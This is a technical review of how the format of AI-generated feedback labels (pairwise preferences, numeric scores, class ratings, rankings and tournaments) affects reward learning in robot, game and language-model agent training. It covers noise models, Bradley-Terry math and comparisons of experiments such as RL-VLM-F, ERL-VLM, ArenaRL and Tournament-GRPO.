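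More informative answers also don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it collects. This happens because fitted rewards can be far too high for actions that the data barely cover. Lowering the fitted rewards of rarely compared actions solves this, and the correction is as necessary for rankings as for pairs.

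### Preferences that are nearly certain

A language model shown a shut drawer and an open one may choose the open one every time. Such easy answers establish the order but pin down the reward gap poorly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example that translates as follows. Image X beats image Y 99% of the time, image Z beats Y 98% of the time, and nobody has compared X with Z. Suppose two reward models fit these data almost equally well, but one puts X's chance of beating Y at 98.01% and the other at 99.99%. The reward gap between X and Y is 3.9 in the first and 9.2 in the second, while the gap between Z and Y is 3.9 in both. The first model therefore treats X and Z as equals, and the second gives X a 99.5% chance of winning. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

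Xu and Kankanhalli saw similar jumps when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. When they fixed one preference at 99%, modest changes in another took the model from almost never to almost always choosing one animal over the other in a pair that was not in the training data. Some jumps occurred outside the range the theory predicts.

They also prove that the probability of a ranking of three or more items is less often this sensitive than the probability of a pair, and conclude that longer rankings produce more robust models. That conclusion seems stronger than the proof, because the theorem is about the probability of a complete ranking, while the agent trains on rewards, and a given reward gap implies the same pairwise probability in both models. Comparing items of similar quality addresses the problem more directly, because the results of those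 comparisons constrain the reward gap.

### What random flips do to the reward

Now suppose that the labeler forms the right preference but reports the opposite with probability $e$, whatever the pair. If the true probability of preferring the first item is $p$, the observed probability is

$$q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p$$

This is the constant-error case of a formula in Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. With an error rate of $e=0.2$, a true preference of $p=0.9$ appears as $q=0.74$. The Bradley-Terry gap, which is the log-odds of the preference, falls by about half, from $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. The order of the two options stays the same as long as $e$ is below 0.5, because $q$ is then on the same side of one half as $p$.

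| Flip rate | Observed preference when the true one is 0.9 | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed for a closely matched pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |

The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$. Extra labels restore precision, but the gap stays too small however many are collected. Large gaps also shrink by a larger fraction than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a true preference of 0.6 keeps 59% of its gap, while one of 0.99 keeps 29%. This distorts the spacing of the rewards, which can matter when an agent adds them up over many steps.

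If the flip rate is known, the remedy is to put the flips into the loss. With $P$ for the reward model's probability that the first item is better, and $\mu$ for the label as before, the corrected loss is

$$L=-\mu\log\big[e+(1-2e)P\big]-(1-\mu)\log\big[e+(1-2e)(1-P)\big]$$

For an observed preference of 0.74 and $e=0.2$, this loss is lowest at $P=0.9$, the true value. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This is the same correction with $e=0.05$, since half of random answers are right by chance.

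Overestimating the flip rate is dangerous because the loss can then keep falling as the gap grows, as it does when the labeler always gives the same answer. For example, if the true rate is 0.1 and the loss uses 0.2, an observed preference of 0.82 exceeds 0.8, the highest value the formula can produce.

### Errors that repeat

In all these calculations, errors are independent, apart from the different scales that Wang and Shah allow. But a language model's errors can depend on what the images show and recur when it labels the same images again. Suppose the noise of 0.1 in the earlier scores combines an error that stays the same for each image, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and fresh noise in each answer, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Averaging repeated answers removes only the fresh noise, so even with unlimited repeats, the scores order the pair correctly only 81% of the time,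 instead of approaching 100%.

For preferences, the average flip rate can hide the same problem. A rate of 20% might mean that every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, which preserves the correct order. It might also mean that the labeler is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because a shadow makes a shut drawer look open. More labels on the pairs it gets wrong only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order. The corrected loss cannot fix this because it uses one flip rate for every pair.

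Li and colleagues simulated several such patterns in walking, running and object-handling tasks, including errors concentrated on similar trajectories. In some settings these errors severely impaired a leading method for filtering out bad labels, and ordinary preference learning with no filter did better in most settings. The researchers also found that language models' errors resembled the simulated patterns.

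## Training experiments with robots and game agents

The most direct way to compare label formats is to train agents that differ only in their labels and count how often each one completes the task. Few researchers have compared label formats by training robots or game agents, and their results conflict. Most of them also changed something besides the format, such as the loss or the amount of behavior shown in each question.

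### Scores between 0 and 1

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared pairwise preferences with numeric scores on seven simulated tasks. Three came from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The gripper started close to the object in these tasks, so the arm had less to learn than in the standard versions. Three more involved soft materials or liquids: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The last was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright.

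Google's Gemini-Pro labeled every task except cloth folding, where it did badly and OpenAI's GPT-4V replaced it. The limit was 20,000 queries for each Meta-World task, 12,000 each for the rope and water tasks, and 10,000 for CartPole. Cloth folding was limited to 500 because of a usage quota on GPT-4V. The agents trained on scores had the same number of queries at the same points in training, and the same reward model and policy designs. However, each of their queries asked for a number between 0 and 1 for a single image, and the reward model learned from these numbers by regression. The pairwise version therefore showed the labeler twice as many images, though it discarded answers that indicated no difference.

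Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on seven tasks. Averaged over five runs, agents trained on a language model's pairwise preferences did better on every task than agents trained on its numeric scores. They also did at least as well as agents trained on ground-truth preferences on every task except cloth folding. The results were published as learning curves, without stating the size of the gaps.

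To see what had gone wrong with the scores, the team ran the finished reward models on successful attempts at the three Meta-World tasks. A good reward should rise as the attempt progresses. On the drawer task, the reward learned from pairs was bumpy but peaked when the drawer was furthest out, while the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout. Wang and colleagues think this happened because Gemini gave most training images a score of 0.

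A reward model trained by regression on numeric scores can reach a low loss without telling images apart. Suppose 95 of 100 images have a score of 0 and the other five have a score of 0.5. A reward model that outputs 0 for every image has a mean squared error of only 0.0125, so training has little error left to correct, but the agent learns nothing from that reward. When the labels are pairwise preferences, a reward model that treats all images alike predicts a 50% chance that either image in a pair is preferred. Its loss is 0.69 on every labeled pair, and it can reduce that loss only by telling images apart.

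The experiment is strong evidence against combining fine-grained scores with plain regression. Wang and colleagues did not test scores with a correction for the many zeros, so it is less clear how much of the failure came from the scores themselves.

### A few classes instead of a number

Luu and colleagues got the opposite result in 2025 with ERL-VLM, which uses ratings. They used the same three Meta-World tasks and 20 kitchen tasks from ALFRED, a simulator in which a robot moves around rooms and follows written instructions, such as "put a mug in the fridge". They grouped the kitchen tasks into four types (picking up, placing, cooling and cleaning objects), for seven comparisons in all. The labeler was Gemini-1.5-Pro. Ratings and pairs each had a budget of 10,000 queries for each Meta-World task and 1,500 for ALFRED, and each result is an average of three runs.

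Ratings outperformed every other method in six of the seven comparisons. On the drawer task, pairwise preferences did about as well as ratings. In ALFRED, agents trained on pairwise preferences learned almost nothing, while agents trained on ratings were better at picking up and placing objects than agents trained on the simulator's own reward, which arrives only when a task is complete.

Luu and colleagues attribute the failure of pairwise preferences in ALFRED to the small query budget. They trained a single agent on all 20 tasks, so the 1,500 queries came to 75 per task. An initial round of training with three human demonstrations per task used about 1,000 of them, leaving roughly 25 queries per task for the agent's own behavior. That is very little information for learning a household task if each preference carries at most one bit.

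But ratings provided more information per query than preferences did. The rating prompt for ALFRED contains one series of images and requires a rating for every step, while the pairwise prompt contains two series and requires one answer. In several of the paper's examples, a single rating request covers between 7 and 15 steps. If each request counted as one query, the reward model got around ten ratings for every preference. The ratings also showed when something useful had happened. In one example, the labeler rated ten steps of walking through the kitchen as bad, the step before the robot picked up a mug as average, and the pickup itself as good. With only a preference for the whole series, the reward model would have had to infer which of the twelve steps mattered.

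The rating prompt, unlike the pairwise prompt, also told the labeler to rate a step "average" if it was critical to reaching the goal, for example because the target object had come into view. This rewards the robot for finding the object, which could explain how ratings beat the simulator's reward. The ALFRED results are therefore good evidence for labeling individual steps with clear definitions, but weaker evidence on how ratings compare with preferences.

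The Meta-World comparison was fairer because both methods labeled single images, but the two prompts described the sweeping goal differently. The pairwise prompt asked for the distance between the cube and the hole to be minimized, while the rating prompt asked for the cube to lie on the hole, which is closer to how the simulator defines success. For soccer, Luu and colleagues could not reproduce the performance that Wang and colleagues had reported for pairwise preferences, so they used their own lower result in the comparison. The drawer prompts gave nearly the same goal, and the drawer was the only task on which pairwise preferences performed about as well as ratings.

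The team also varied the number of classes. Two classes worked best for sweeping and three for the drawer, while four made performance worse on both. Luu and colleagues suggest that this reflects the tasks, because a cube is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open. More classes could carry more information, but the labeler has to use them consistently. Gemini sometimes rated a successfully opened drawer bad or very bad when given four classes, and sometimes rated one bad when given two. Luu and colleagues recommend rating a successful attempt several times before choosing the number of classes for a new task. This takes little effort, but the number of classes is an extra setting to tune that pairwise preferences don't have.

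### Why the two studies disagree

| | RL-VLM-F (2024) | ERL-VLM (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to pairs | Any number from 0 to 1 | One of a few named classes |
| How the reward model learned from it | Plain regression | Noise-robust loss, with all classes in every batch |
| Labeler | Gemini-Pro, or GPT-4V for cloth | Gemini-1.5-Pro |
| Behavior shown | Single images | Single images in Meta-World, series of images in ALFRED |
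| Query budget | Up to 500 to 20,000 per task | 10,000 per Meta-World task, 75 per ALFRED task |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| Result | Pairs ahead on 7 of 7 | Ratings ahead on 6 of 7 |

The second row of the table is probably the most important. Plain rating-based learning can collapse to predicting the most common label, much as the 2024 reward model learned to predict zero. ERL-VLM used a robust loss and balanced batches to prevent this.

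Luu and colleagues tested plain rating-based learning on the three Meta-World tasks, and it did worse than the full ERL-VLM method. On the drawer task, pairs did about as well as ERL-VLM, so they must have beaten plain ratings. The paper does not directly compare pairs with plain ratings on sweeping or soccer, and it includes no test of plain ratings in ALFRED. Its results therefore support ratings with ERL-VLM's corrections, but leave open whether ratings would beat pairs without them on these other tasks.

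Luu and colleagues also tested the same robust loss on pairs. It helped only slightly, and they concluded that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem than wrong labels. However, they gave pairs no counterpart to the balanced batches. They could, for example, have chosen pairs whose images show different amounts of progress instead of drawing them at random.

How an agent learns from labels can matter as much as the labels themselves. In the PLARE study, Luu and colleagues gave two methods the same Gemini preferences on four Meta-World tasks, with 10,000 comparisons of short image series per task and four runs each. Agents trained through a reward model succeeded in 61.7% of attempts on average, compared with 70.0% for agents trained directly on the preferences. On the drawer task, the success rates were 67.4% and 84.9%, respectively. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model might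 have needed more tuning. Comparisons between label formats have the same problem, since each format needs its own loss and settings.

In the same study, agents performed better when ties were discarded, although this uses queries that yield no training labels, a complaint made about pairwise methods. Gemini called between 3% and 36% of pairs equal, depending on the task. Training on those ties, with both segments treated as equally good, lowered success on all four tasks by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points compared with leaving them out.

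A direct comparison of the three formats under equally careful training is missing. It would train reward models on scores from 0 to 1, ratings in a few classes, and pairwise preferences for the same images, with balanced sampling and a robust loss for each. The 2024 study had no ratings and the 2025 study had no continuous scores, so neither shows whether ratings do better than scores because they are coarser or because of how the reward model learns from them.

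### Helpful or unhelpful in a dungeon game

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* compared two-class labels, the coarsest possible rating, with pairwise preferences in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. The game describes events in short text messages, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either marked each message as helpful or unhelpful, or picked the better of two. Agents received the resulting reward in addition to the game's own. Each agent trained for two billion steps, with five runs for each method.

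Agents had four tasks: raising the game score, finding a character called the Oracle, reaching the staircase on the third level, and reaching the staircase on the fourth. The researchers saw no significant gain from pairwise preferences over a classifier trained on the two-class labels, even though only the preferences can distinguish a few gold pieces from a rare treasure. They suggest that preferences would help more later in the game, where messages are more varied.

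This comparison was also confounded. The two-class prompt included four worked examples, while the pairwise prompt had none. The pairwise reward model, on the other hand, received the state of the game as well as the message. Pairs also take longer to label, so the pairwise agents had fewer labels. The smaller number of labels probably mattered little, because using four processors instead of one for labeling barely changed the agents' performance.

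In one version, the researchers removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs to compare, which left about 70,000 different messages. The pairwise agents then failed to learn, probably because the blank message, the most common one in the game, now came up no more often than any rare one, so the reward model estimated its reward poorly. Two-class labels are less vulnerable to this problem because one label shows directly whether a message is helpful, whereas a pairwise reward depends on what the message was compared with.

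### Rankings of three, four and five images

In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues tested whether a language model could rank several images at once instead of only comparing two. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on three Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button). Every 500 steps after the warm-up, they drew four groups of images at random from the agent's stored experience and had the model compare or rank the images in each group. This rate is close to the five queries per 500 steps in RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM. The total query budget was much smaller, mainly because each run lasted only 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as ERL-VLM's Meta-World runs.

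The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training, with the standard error over five runs. "Full" means the reward model learned from the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce loss, and "split" means it learned from the pairs implied by the ranking. The last column is the simple average of the three tasks. The oracle is a reference agent that does not depend on GPT-5.6 Luna's labels.

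| Labels | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one-stage prompt | 89 ± 5.1 | 39 ± 20.5 | 38 ± 15.9 | 55 |
| Pairs, two-stage prompt | 92 ± 4.9 | 39 ± 16.2 | 28 ± 12.3 | 53 |
| Rankings of 3, full | 74 ± 10.7 | 40 ± 16.4 | 22 ± 5.6 | 45 |
| Rankings of 4, full | 86 ± 3.7 | 48 ± 19.3 | 41 ± 18.4 | 58 |
| Rankings of 5, full | 81 ± 10.2 | 54 ± 13.2 | 26 ± 6.2 | 54 |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 18.7 | 36 ± 13.2 | 54 |
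| Rankings of 4, split | 84 ± 9.1 | 52 ± 16.0 | 45 ± 8.2 | 60 |
| Rankings of 5, split | 89 ± 7.1 | 47 ± 22.0 | 7 ± 4.4 | 48 |
| Oracle | 86 ± 10.4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 88 ± 8.0 | 91 |

Pairs had the highest average on the drawer task, and rankings had the highest on the other two. But results varied widely between runs. On the door task, the five agents trained on one-stage pairs finished with success rates of 0%, 0%, 75%, 20% and 100%. Rankings' largest advantage over pairs on that task was 54% to 39%. Katkuri and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant. A paired t-test on their published results gives p = 0.54 for rankings against one-stage pairs and p = 0.24 against two-stage pairs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

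Katkuri and colleagues stress that on every task at least one ranking size was competitive with the other methods. This standard favors rankings, because they were tested at three sizes and pairs have only one. The best size varied by task. With the full loss, rankings of four did best on the drawer and button tasks, and rankings of five did best on the door task.

They tested the full loss against the split loss in nine comparisons. Only one comparison, for rankings of five on the button task, had a p-value below 0.05, with the full loss ahead by 26% to 7% (p = 0.045). A Holm correction for the number of tests raised that p-value to 0.405, which is consistent with the small difference that theory predicts.

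The lack of a clear advantage for rankings over pairs is more surprising. In theory, a ranking of four is worth about 3.8 separate comparisons, and every method labeled the same number of groups, so rankings should have given the reward model far more information. GPT-5.6 Luna may rank several images less reliably than it compares two. The prompt also required a complete order, so larger groups produced more labels for nearly identical images. Or the advantage may be real but too small to detect with five runs.

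More information did seem to help on the drawer task. Reducing the number of three-image rankings per round from four to one lowered success from 74% to 49% with the full loss and from 83% to 55% with the split loss. Changing how the images were chosen had an even larger effect. In three runs with one ranking per round, agents succeeded 27% of the time when images were chosen at random and 93% of the time when each group showed different stages of the task. The agents trained on different stages used 182 rankings and did about as well as agents trained on 728 random pairs. Three runs are very few, but success rose in all three, from 0%, 65% and 15% to 80%, 100% and 100%.

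This result also suggests that pairwise studies might benefit from choosing images for variety, which avoids the indistinguishable images that random draws often contain. Katkuri and colleagues did not test this selection method with pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on ranking three images at a time.

On the door task, varying the groups was not enough by itself. Success was 25% with one ranking of varied groups per round and 62% with five, again over three runs. No format came close to the oracle on the door task or the button task, which suggests that the choice between pairs and rankings was not the main obstacle there.

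The tasks also suited the labeler. The team had to try several camera positions and found that the models they tested had trouble with scenes that involved grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, never produced a successful agent in preliminary tests on a task that only requires the arm to reach a target. Because no agent was trained on scores, the experiment compares ways of asking for a ranking but doesn't test whether scores or comparisons work better.

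### Asking for an analysis first

Most of these robot studies used a two-stage prompt, in which the labeler writes an analysis before giving a label. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the second request contains the questions from the first and the labeler's answers. The second request needs only text, so a language model without vision could handle it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether using separate prompts helped by combining the questions and the request for a label into one. The resulting agents did worse on three of the four tasks (drawer, soccer, sweeping and rope). The single prompt contained the same questions, so the benefit seems to come from finishing the analysis before choosing a label, although the study doesn't isolate the reason.

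The results of Katkuri and colleagues suggest that newer models may gain less from a two-stage prompt. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two-stage prompt did slightly better than a one-stage prompt on the drawer (92% against 89%), equally well on the door, and worse on the button (28% against 38%). None of these gaps is large compared with the variation between runs. The two-stage prompt also allowed the model to report no difference, while the one-stage prompt required a choice. Neither the extra analysis nor the option to abstain had a visible benefit.

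The prompt probably doesn't explain why scores did worse than pairwise preferences in Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments but ratings did better in Luu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, because both groups prompted the model in two stages for both kinds of label.

### Progress scores and comparisons together

Several recent projects train one large reward model for many robots and tasks, rather than one for each. The usual label is a progress score based on the timing of a successful demonstration, so an image halfway through gets 0.5 and the last one gets 1. These labels are easy to produce, but they assume that a robot makes steady progress. Liang and colleagues report that when a robot moves without achieving anything or loses earlier progress, the scores from most of the models they evaluated still track elapsed time.

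It is hard to assign a progress score to a half-finished or botched attempt. *Robometer* keeps progress scores for successful demonstrations and adds comparisons between videos. These comparisons come from how its collection of over a million trajectories was assembled, not from a labeler. It ranks an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video of the requested task above a video of a different one, and a clip played forwards above one that partly runs backwards.

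In *Robometer*, the comparisons helped the model separate good attempts from poor ones, even when the only training videos were expert demonstrations. In robot learning experiments, the model led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as those of the best alternative in each category. The alternatives also differed in their training data and design, so these figures don't show how much the comparisons contributed.

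Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Event2Reward*. They started every reward model from the same network, already trained on progress scores, and continued training with different kinds of additional labels. They then used each model to train agents on four simulated robot-arm tasks from LIBERO-10, with five runs of up to 1.2 million steps. Adding comparisons between moments of the same attempt produced better agents than adding preferences between whole attempts. Combining progress scores with within-attempt comparisons also worked better than using either alone.

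The agent's extra reward at each step is roughly the change in the progress that the reward model predicts. If a robot lifts a cup toward a shelf and drops it, predicted progress might fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the agent should lose about 0.3 at that step. Comparing the moments before and after the drop teaches the reward model that the drop reduced progress. A preference for one whole attempt over another does not teach it this, because a failed attempt may contain useful progress and a successful one may include a dropped cup that the robot picked up again.

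A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped make these labels by marking where progress stalled, reversed or recovered in recordings of real robots. People annotated the same recordings independently and reviewed disagreements. The labels did not require numeric progress scores, such as 20% or 30% for a dropped cup. In tests on physical robots, 30 minutes of training with the full system gave an average success rate of 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for *Robometer*. On three other handling tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%. Here too, the systems differed in several ways, including the underlying language model.

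In the ALFRED experiment, ratings of single steps produced better agents than preferences between whole segments, much as comparisons of single moments produced better agents than preferences between whole attempts here. The more effective labels in both experiments identified when something went right or wrong, although the ratings were absolute and the comparisons were relative. Some of the apparent effect of label format may therefore come from how much behavior each label covers.

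Combining formats has its own risk, because a labeler's scores and preferences for the same videos often conflict. *TrustRoboReward* warns that such conflicts can keep a reward model from learning to judge consistently, and proposes editing the scores to match the order of the preferences. *Event2Reward* avoids most of these conflicts by taking progress scores from successful attempts in which nothing went wrong and giving no score to the moments that the annotators compared.

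## Training experiments with language-model agents

The agent can itself be a language model, such as one that plans trips or searches the web and writes research reports. These tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers ask a second language model, the labeler, to judge each attempt. They usually train directly on the labeler's judgments instead of fitting a reward model to them. Most of these experiments favor comparisons over scores, partly because of how the standard training algorithm uses rewards.

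### How GRPO amplifies small errors

That algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, typically 8 or 16, and each attempt gets a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the words and tool calls in attempts with positive advantages more likely, and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely.

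Only differences within the group matter. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so GRPO discards the absolute level that scores provide and comparisons don't. Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives the advantages the same overall size whether the attempts differ a lot or hardly at all. If the labeler puts every attempt between 0.8 and 0.9, small errors in its scores can therefore have large effects. Here is an invented example with four attempts:

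| Attempt | True quality | Labeler's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.87 | −1.34 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.45 | −1.26 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.26 |

No score is off by more than 0.04, yet training reinforces the worst attempt and discourages the second-best one most strongly. If the true qualities were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same errors would barely matter, because the advantages would be −1.27, −0.49, 0.34 and 1.42, close to the correct ones.

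Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that this happens in practice because an agent's attempts become more alike as it improves. For one example task, they found that scores varied about as much within a group of attempts as they did when the labeler scored the same attempts repeatedly. Since the variation within a group already includes the labeler's noise, little of it can come from real differences in quality. But one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

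### ArenaRL's five tournaments

ArenaRL ranks the attempts in each group instead of scoring them separately. The labeler sees two attempts side by side, in both orders, and gives each a score that serves only to decide the winner and break ties. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons for a group of 16, so the team tested four cheaper designs:

- In anchor-based ranking, the agent makes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next token, and the labeler compares every other attempt with that one. This gives little information about small differences between the others.
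- In seeded single elimination, the anchor comparisons produce a provisional ranking, which sets the draw for a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so the best two attempts are unlikely to meet in the first round.
- In double elimination, the first draw is random and an attempt drops out after two losses.
- In a Swiss tournament, nobody drops out, and attempts with the same record play each other for a fixed number of rounds.

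The attempt in last place gets a reward of 0, the winner gets 1, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. GRPO then normalizes these rewards as usual. For four attempts, a correct ranking gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however similar the attempts are.

Converting scores to ranks would not have solved the problem in the example above. The noisy scores put the attempts in the order D, A, B, C, so the worst attempt would still have a positive advantage and the second-best would still have the lowest advantage. A tournament helps only if the labeler orders attempts more accurately when it sees them together. Shah and colleagues found that people did so on most of the tasks in their study, but language models may not.

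The team tested the designs on travel planning. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the labeler was the larger Qwen3-Max. The agent could look up places, routes, flights and trains. Two language models, the evaluators, compared the agent's work with a fixed set of baseline attempts. The table gives the share of comparisons the agent won, excluding ties, after training with groups of eight.

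| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within half a point of comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. The test had only 250 requests, so a win rate of around 33% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if each request counts as one independent comparison. Every design clearly improved the agent, but the results are too noisy to rank the best few.

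### What the labeler could see

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used seeded elimination and increased the group size to 16. The agent's win rate on travel planning rose to 41.8%. An agent trained with GRPO on scores reached 16.4%, no improvement over the fine-tuned starting model. On three writing benchmarks, the average rose from 72.2 before reinforcement learning to 80.3 with ArenaRL and 73.6 with GRPO on scores.

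The gap was also large for research reports, at 64.3% to 25.2%. These win rates cover only the requests for which the agent produced a valid answer. The agent trained on scores produced valid answers for 17 of 100 requests, down from 32 before reinforcement learning, while ArenaRL's agent did so for 99. The team attributes the failures mainly to attempts that contained more text than the model could handle.

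But the scoring labeler received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's labeler also received the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The evaluators judged the process as well as the answer, with separate criteria for planning and tool use on the research task. So only ArenaRL's agent had been trained with feedback on its process, which counted in the evaluation.

A follow-up, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), makes this less of a concern. It tested two older comparison methods whose labeler saw only final answers. Writing-Zero compares each answer with a randomly chosen reference and gives the answer a positive or negative advantage. Pref-GRPO, first developed for image generators, compares every pair of answers in a group and uses each answer's win rate as its reward.

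| Method | What the labeler does | What it sees | Travel | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Scores each attempt | Answer | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Writing-Zero | Compares with a random reference | Answer | 25.8% | 40.1% |
| Pref-GRPO | Compares all pairs | Answer | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| ArenaRL, retrained | Runs a seeded tournament | Answer and process | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| ArenaFlow | Runs a seeded tournament and identifies key steps and strategies | Answer and process | 55.4% | 69.1% |

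On travel planning, Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs of final answers, had almost twice the win rate of GRPO, which scores each answer. This is much better evidence for comparisons than ArenaRL's original test, though Pref-GRPO made 7.5 times as many calls to the labeler. With that many calls, GRPO could have averaged seven scores per answer, which would have cut independent noise by more than half, but the study didn't test this.

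The last two rows are not directly comparable with the first three, because ArenaRL and ArenaFlow started from Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning that the other agents received. Those two rows are comparable with each other, but the difference between their results has little to do with whether the labeler gives scores or comparisons. ArenaFlow's labeler also identifies the steps that helped an attempt win, and in successful attempts those steps get up to twice the advantage of the others. The labeler also records strategies from winning attempts, and the agent's prompt for later tasks includes up to three relevant ones.

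In ArenaFlow, removing the extra credit for key steps lowered the win rate on travel planning from 55.4% to 48.6%. Removing the stored strategies lowered it to 41.2%, so much of the gain came from reusing them. The benefit of crediting individual steps is consistent with the robot experiments, in which labels for single moments worked better than labels for whole attempts. A labeler that gives scores could also identify key steps, but ArenaFlow tested this only with comparisons.

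### One labeler for scores, pairs and tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on research reports. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web and open pages, and made eight attempts at each request. In every condition, the labeler was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and received the same rubric for each request, a list of five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written. The team changed only how the labeler used the rubric and how its answers were converted into rewards.

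In the scoring versions, the labeler gave either one overall score from 0 to 10 or a separate score for each criterion. In the pairwise version, it compared all 28 pairs of attempts, and an attempt's reward was its win rate. In the tournament versions, the attempts were divided at random into groups of two or four, and half of each group advanced. An attempt earned one point for each round it survived.

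With groups of two, the champion gets three points, the runner-up two and the losing semifinalists one each. The other four get none, so a strong attempt that meets the champion in the first round gets the same reward as the worst attempt. To reduce the effect of luck, the team repeated the tournament up to eight times with new draws and added up the points. They tried ten combinations of group size and number of repeats.

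The table shows scores out of 100 on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one and two epochs (passes through the training data). The medians are calculated from the published results.

| Reward | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.13 | – |
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
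| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, median of ten | 47.89 | 53.05 |
| Tournaments, best of ten | 52.28 | 55.09 |

After one epoch, the agent trained on pairwise preferences was 3.5 points ahead of the best scoring method. After two, it had lost that lead to GDPO, a scoring method that had caught up. GDPO normalizes the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, so a criterion on which the attempts differ only slightly still affects the reward. How the scores were combined therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between scores and pairs. The agent trained on one overall score lost all its first-epoch gains in the second epoch.

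The team also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. It scored between 36 and 38 at both checkpoints, whether the labeler gave one score or several. When scores are close together, the division enlarges both the noise and the real differences, so removing it does not make the scores more informative.

Tournaments had the highest results, but the experiments tested ten tournament setups and only one pairwise setup. The median tournament setup beat pairs by 1.6 points after one epoch and 2.5 after two, much smaller margins than the best setup's. More repeats did not reliably help. With groups of two, the scores after the first epoch were 42.40, 51.01, 52.28 and 46.33 for one, two, three and four repeats. The highest of these, with three repeats, fell to 47.81 after the second epoch. The team suggests that different designs suit different stages of training,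 but each result comes from a single training run, so random variation between runs could explain the same pattern.

The same model served as labeler and graded the finished agents, so an agent could do well by learning that model's preferences. To check this, Yang and colleagues regraded the agents from the first epoch with a different model, Qwen3-30B. Pairwise comparison still scored higher than the best method using numeric scores, 35.50 to 33.53, and tournaments with groups of four scored between 38.64 and 43.06, depending on the number of repeats. But GRPO with one score per criterion, which had been the best of the numeric-score methods, fell to last place among the trained agents. The team didn't repeat this check for the second epoch, when GDPO and pairwise comparison were level.

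The differences were small on a separate set of medical questions. Pairwise comparison reached 51.69, the best scoring method reached 50.55, and the tournaments ranged from 51.05 to 52.54.

### Scoring and comparing on the same criteria

The experiments so far changed both the labeler's question and the method for computing rewards. In one test in *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B on general chat requests without tools, each with a rubric of three to five criteria. Their labeler compares every pair of attempts on every criterion, which produces a table of win rates with a row for each attempt and a column for each criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the attempts and doesn't duplicate other criteria. An attempt's reward depends on how close its row is to the best values in the table and how far it is from the worst.

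The researchers also filled the same table with scores. The agent trained on comparisons averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks, and the one trained on scores averaged 57.86. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the kind of question put to the labeler matters in itself.

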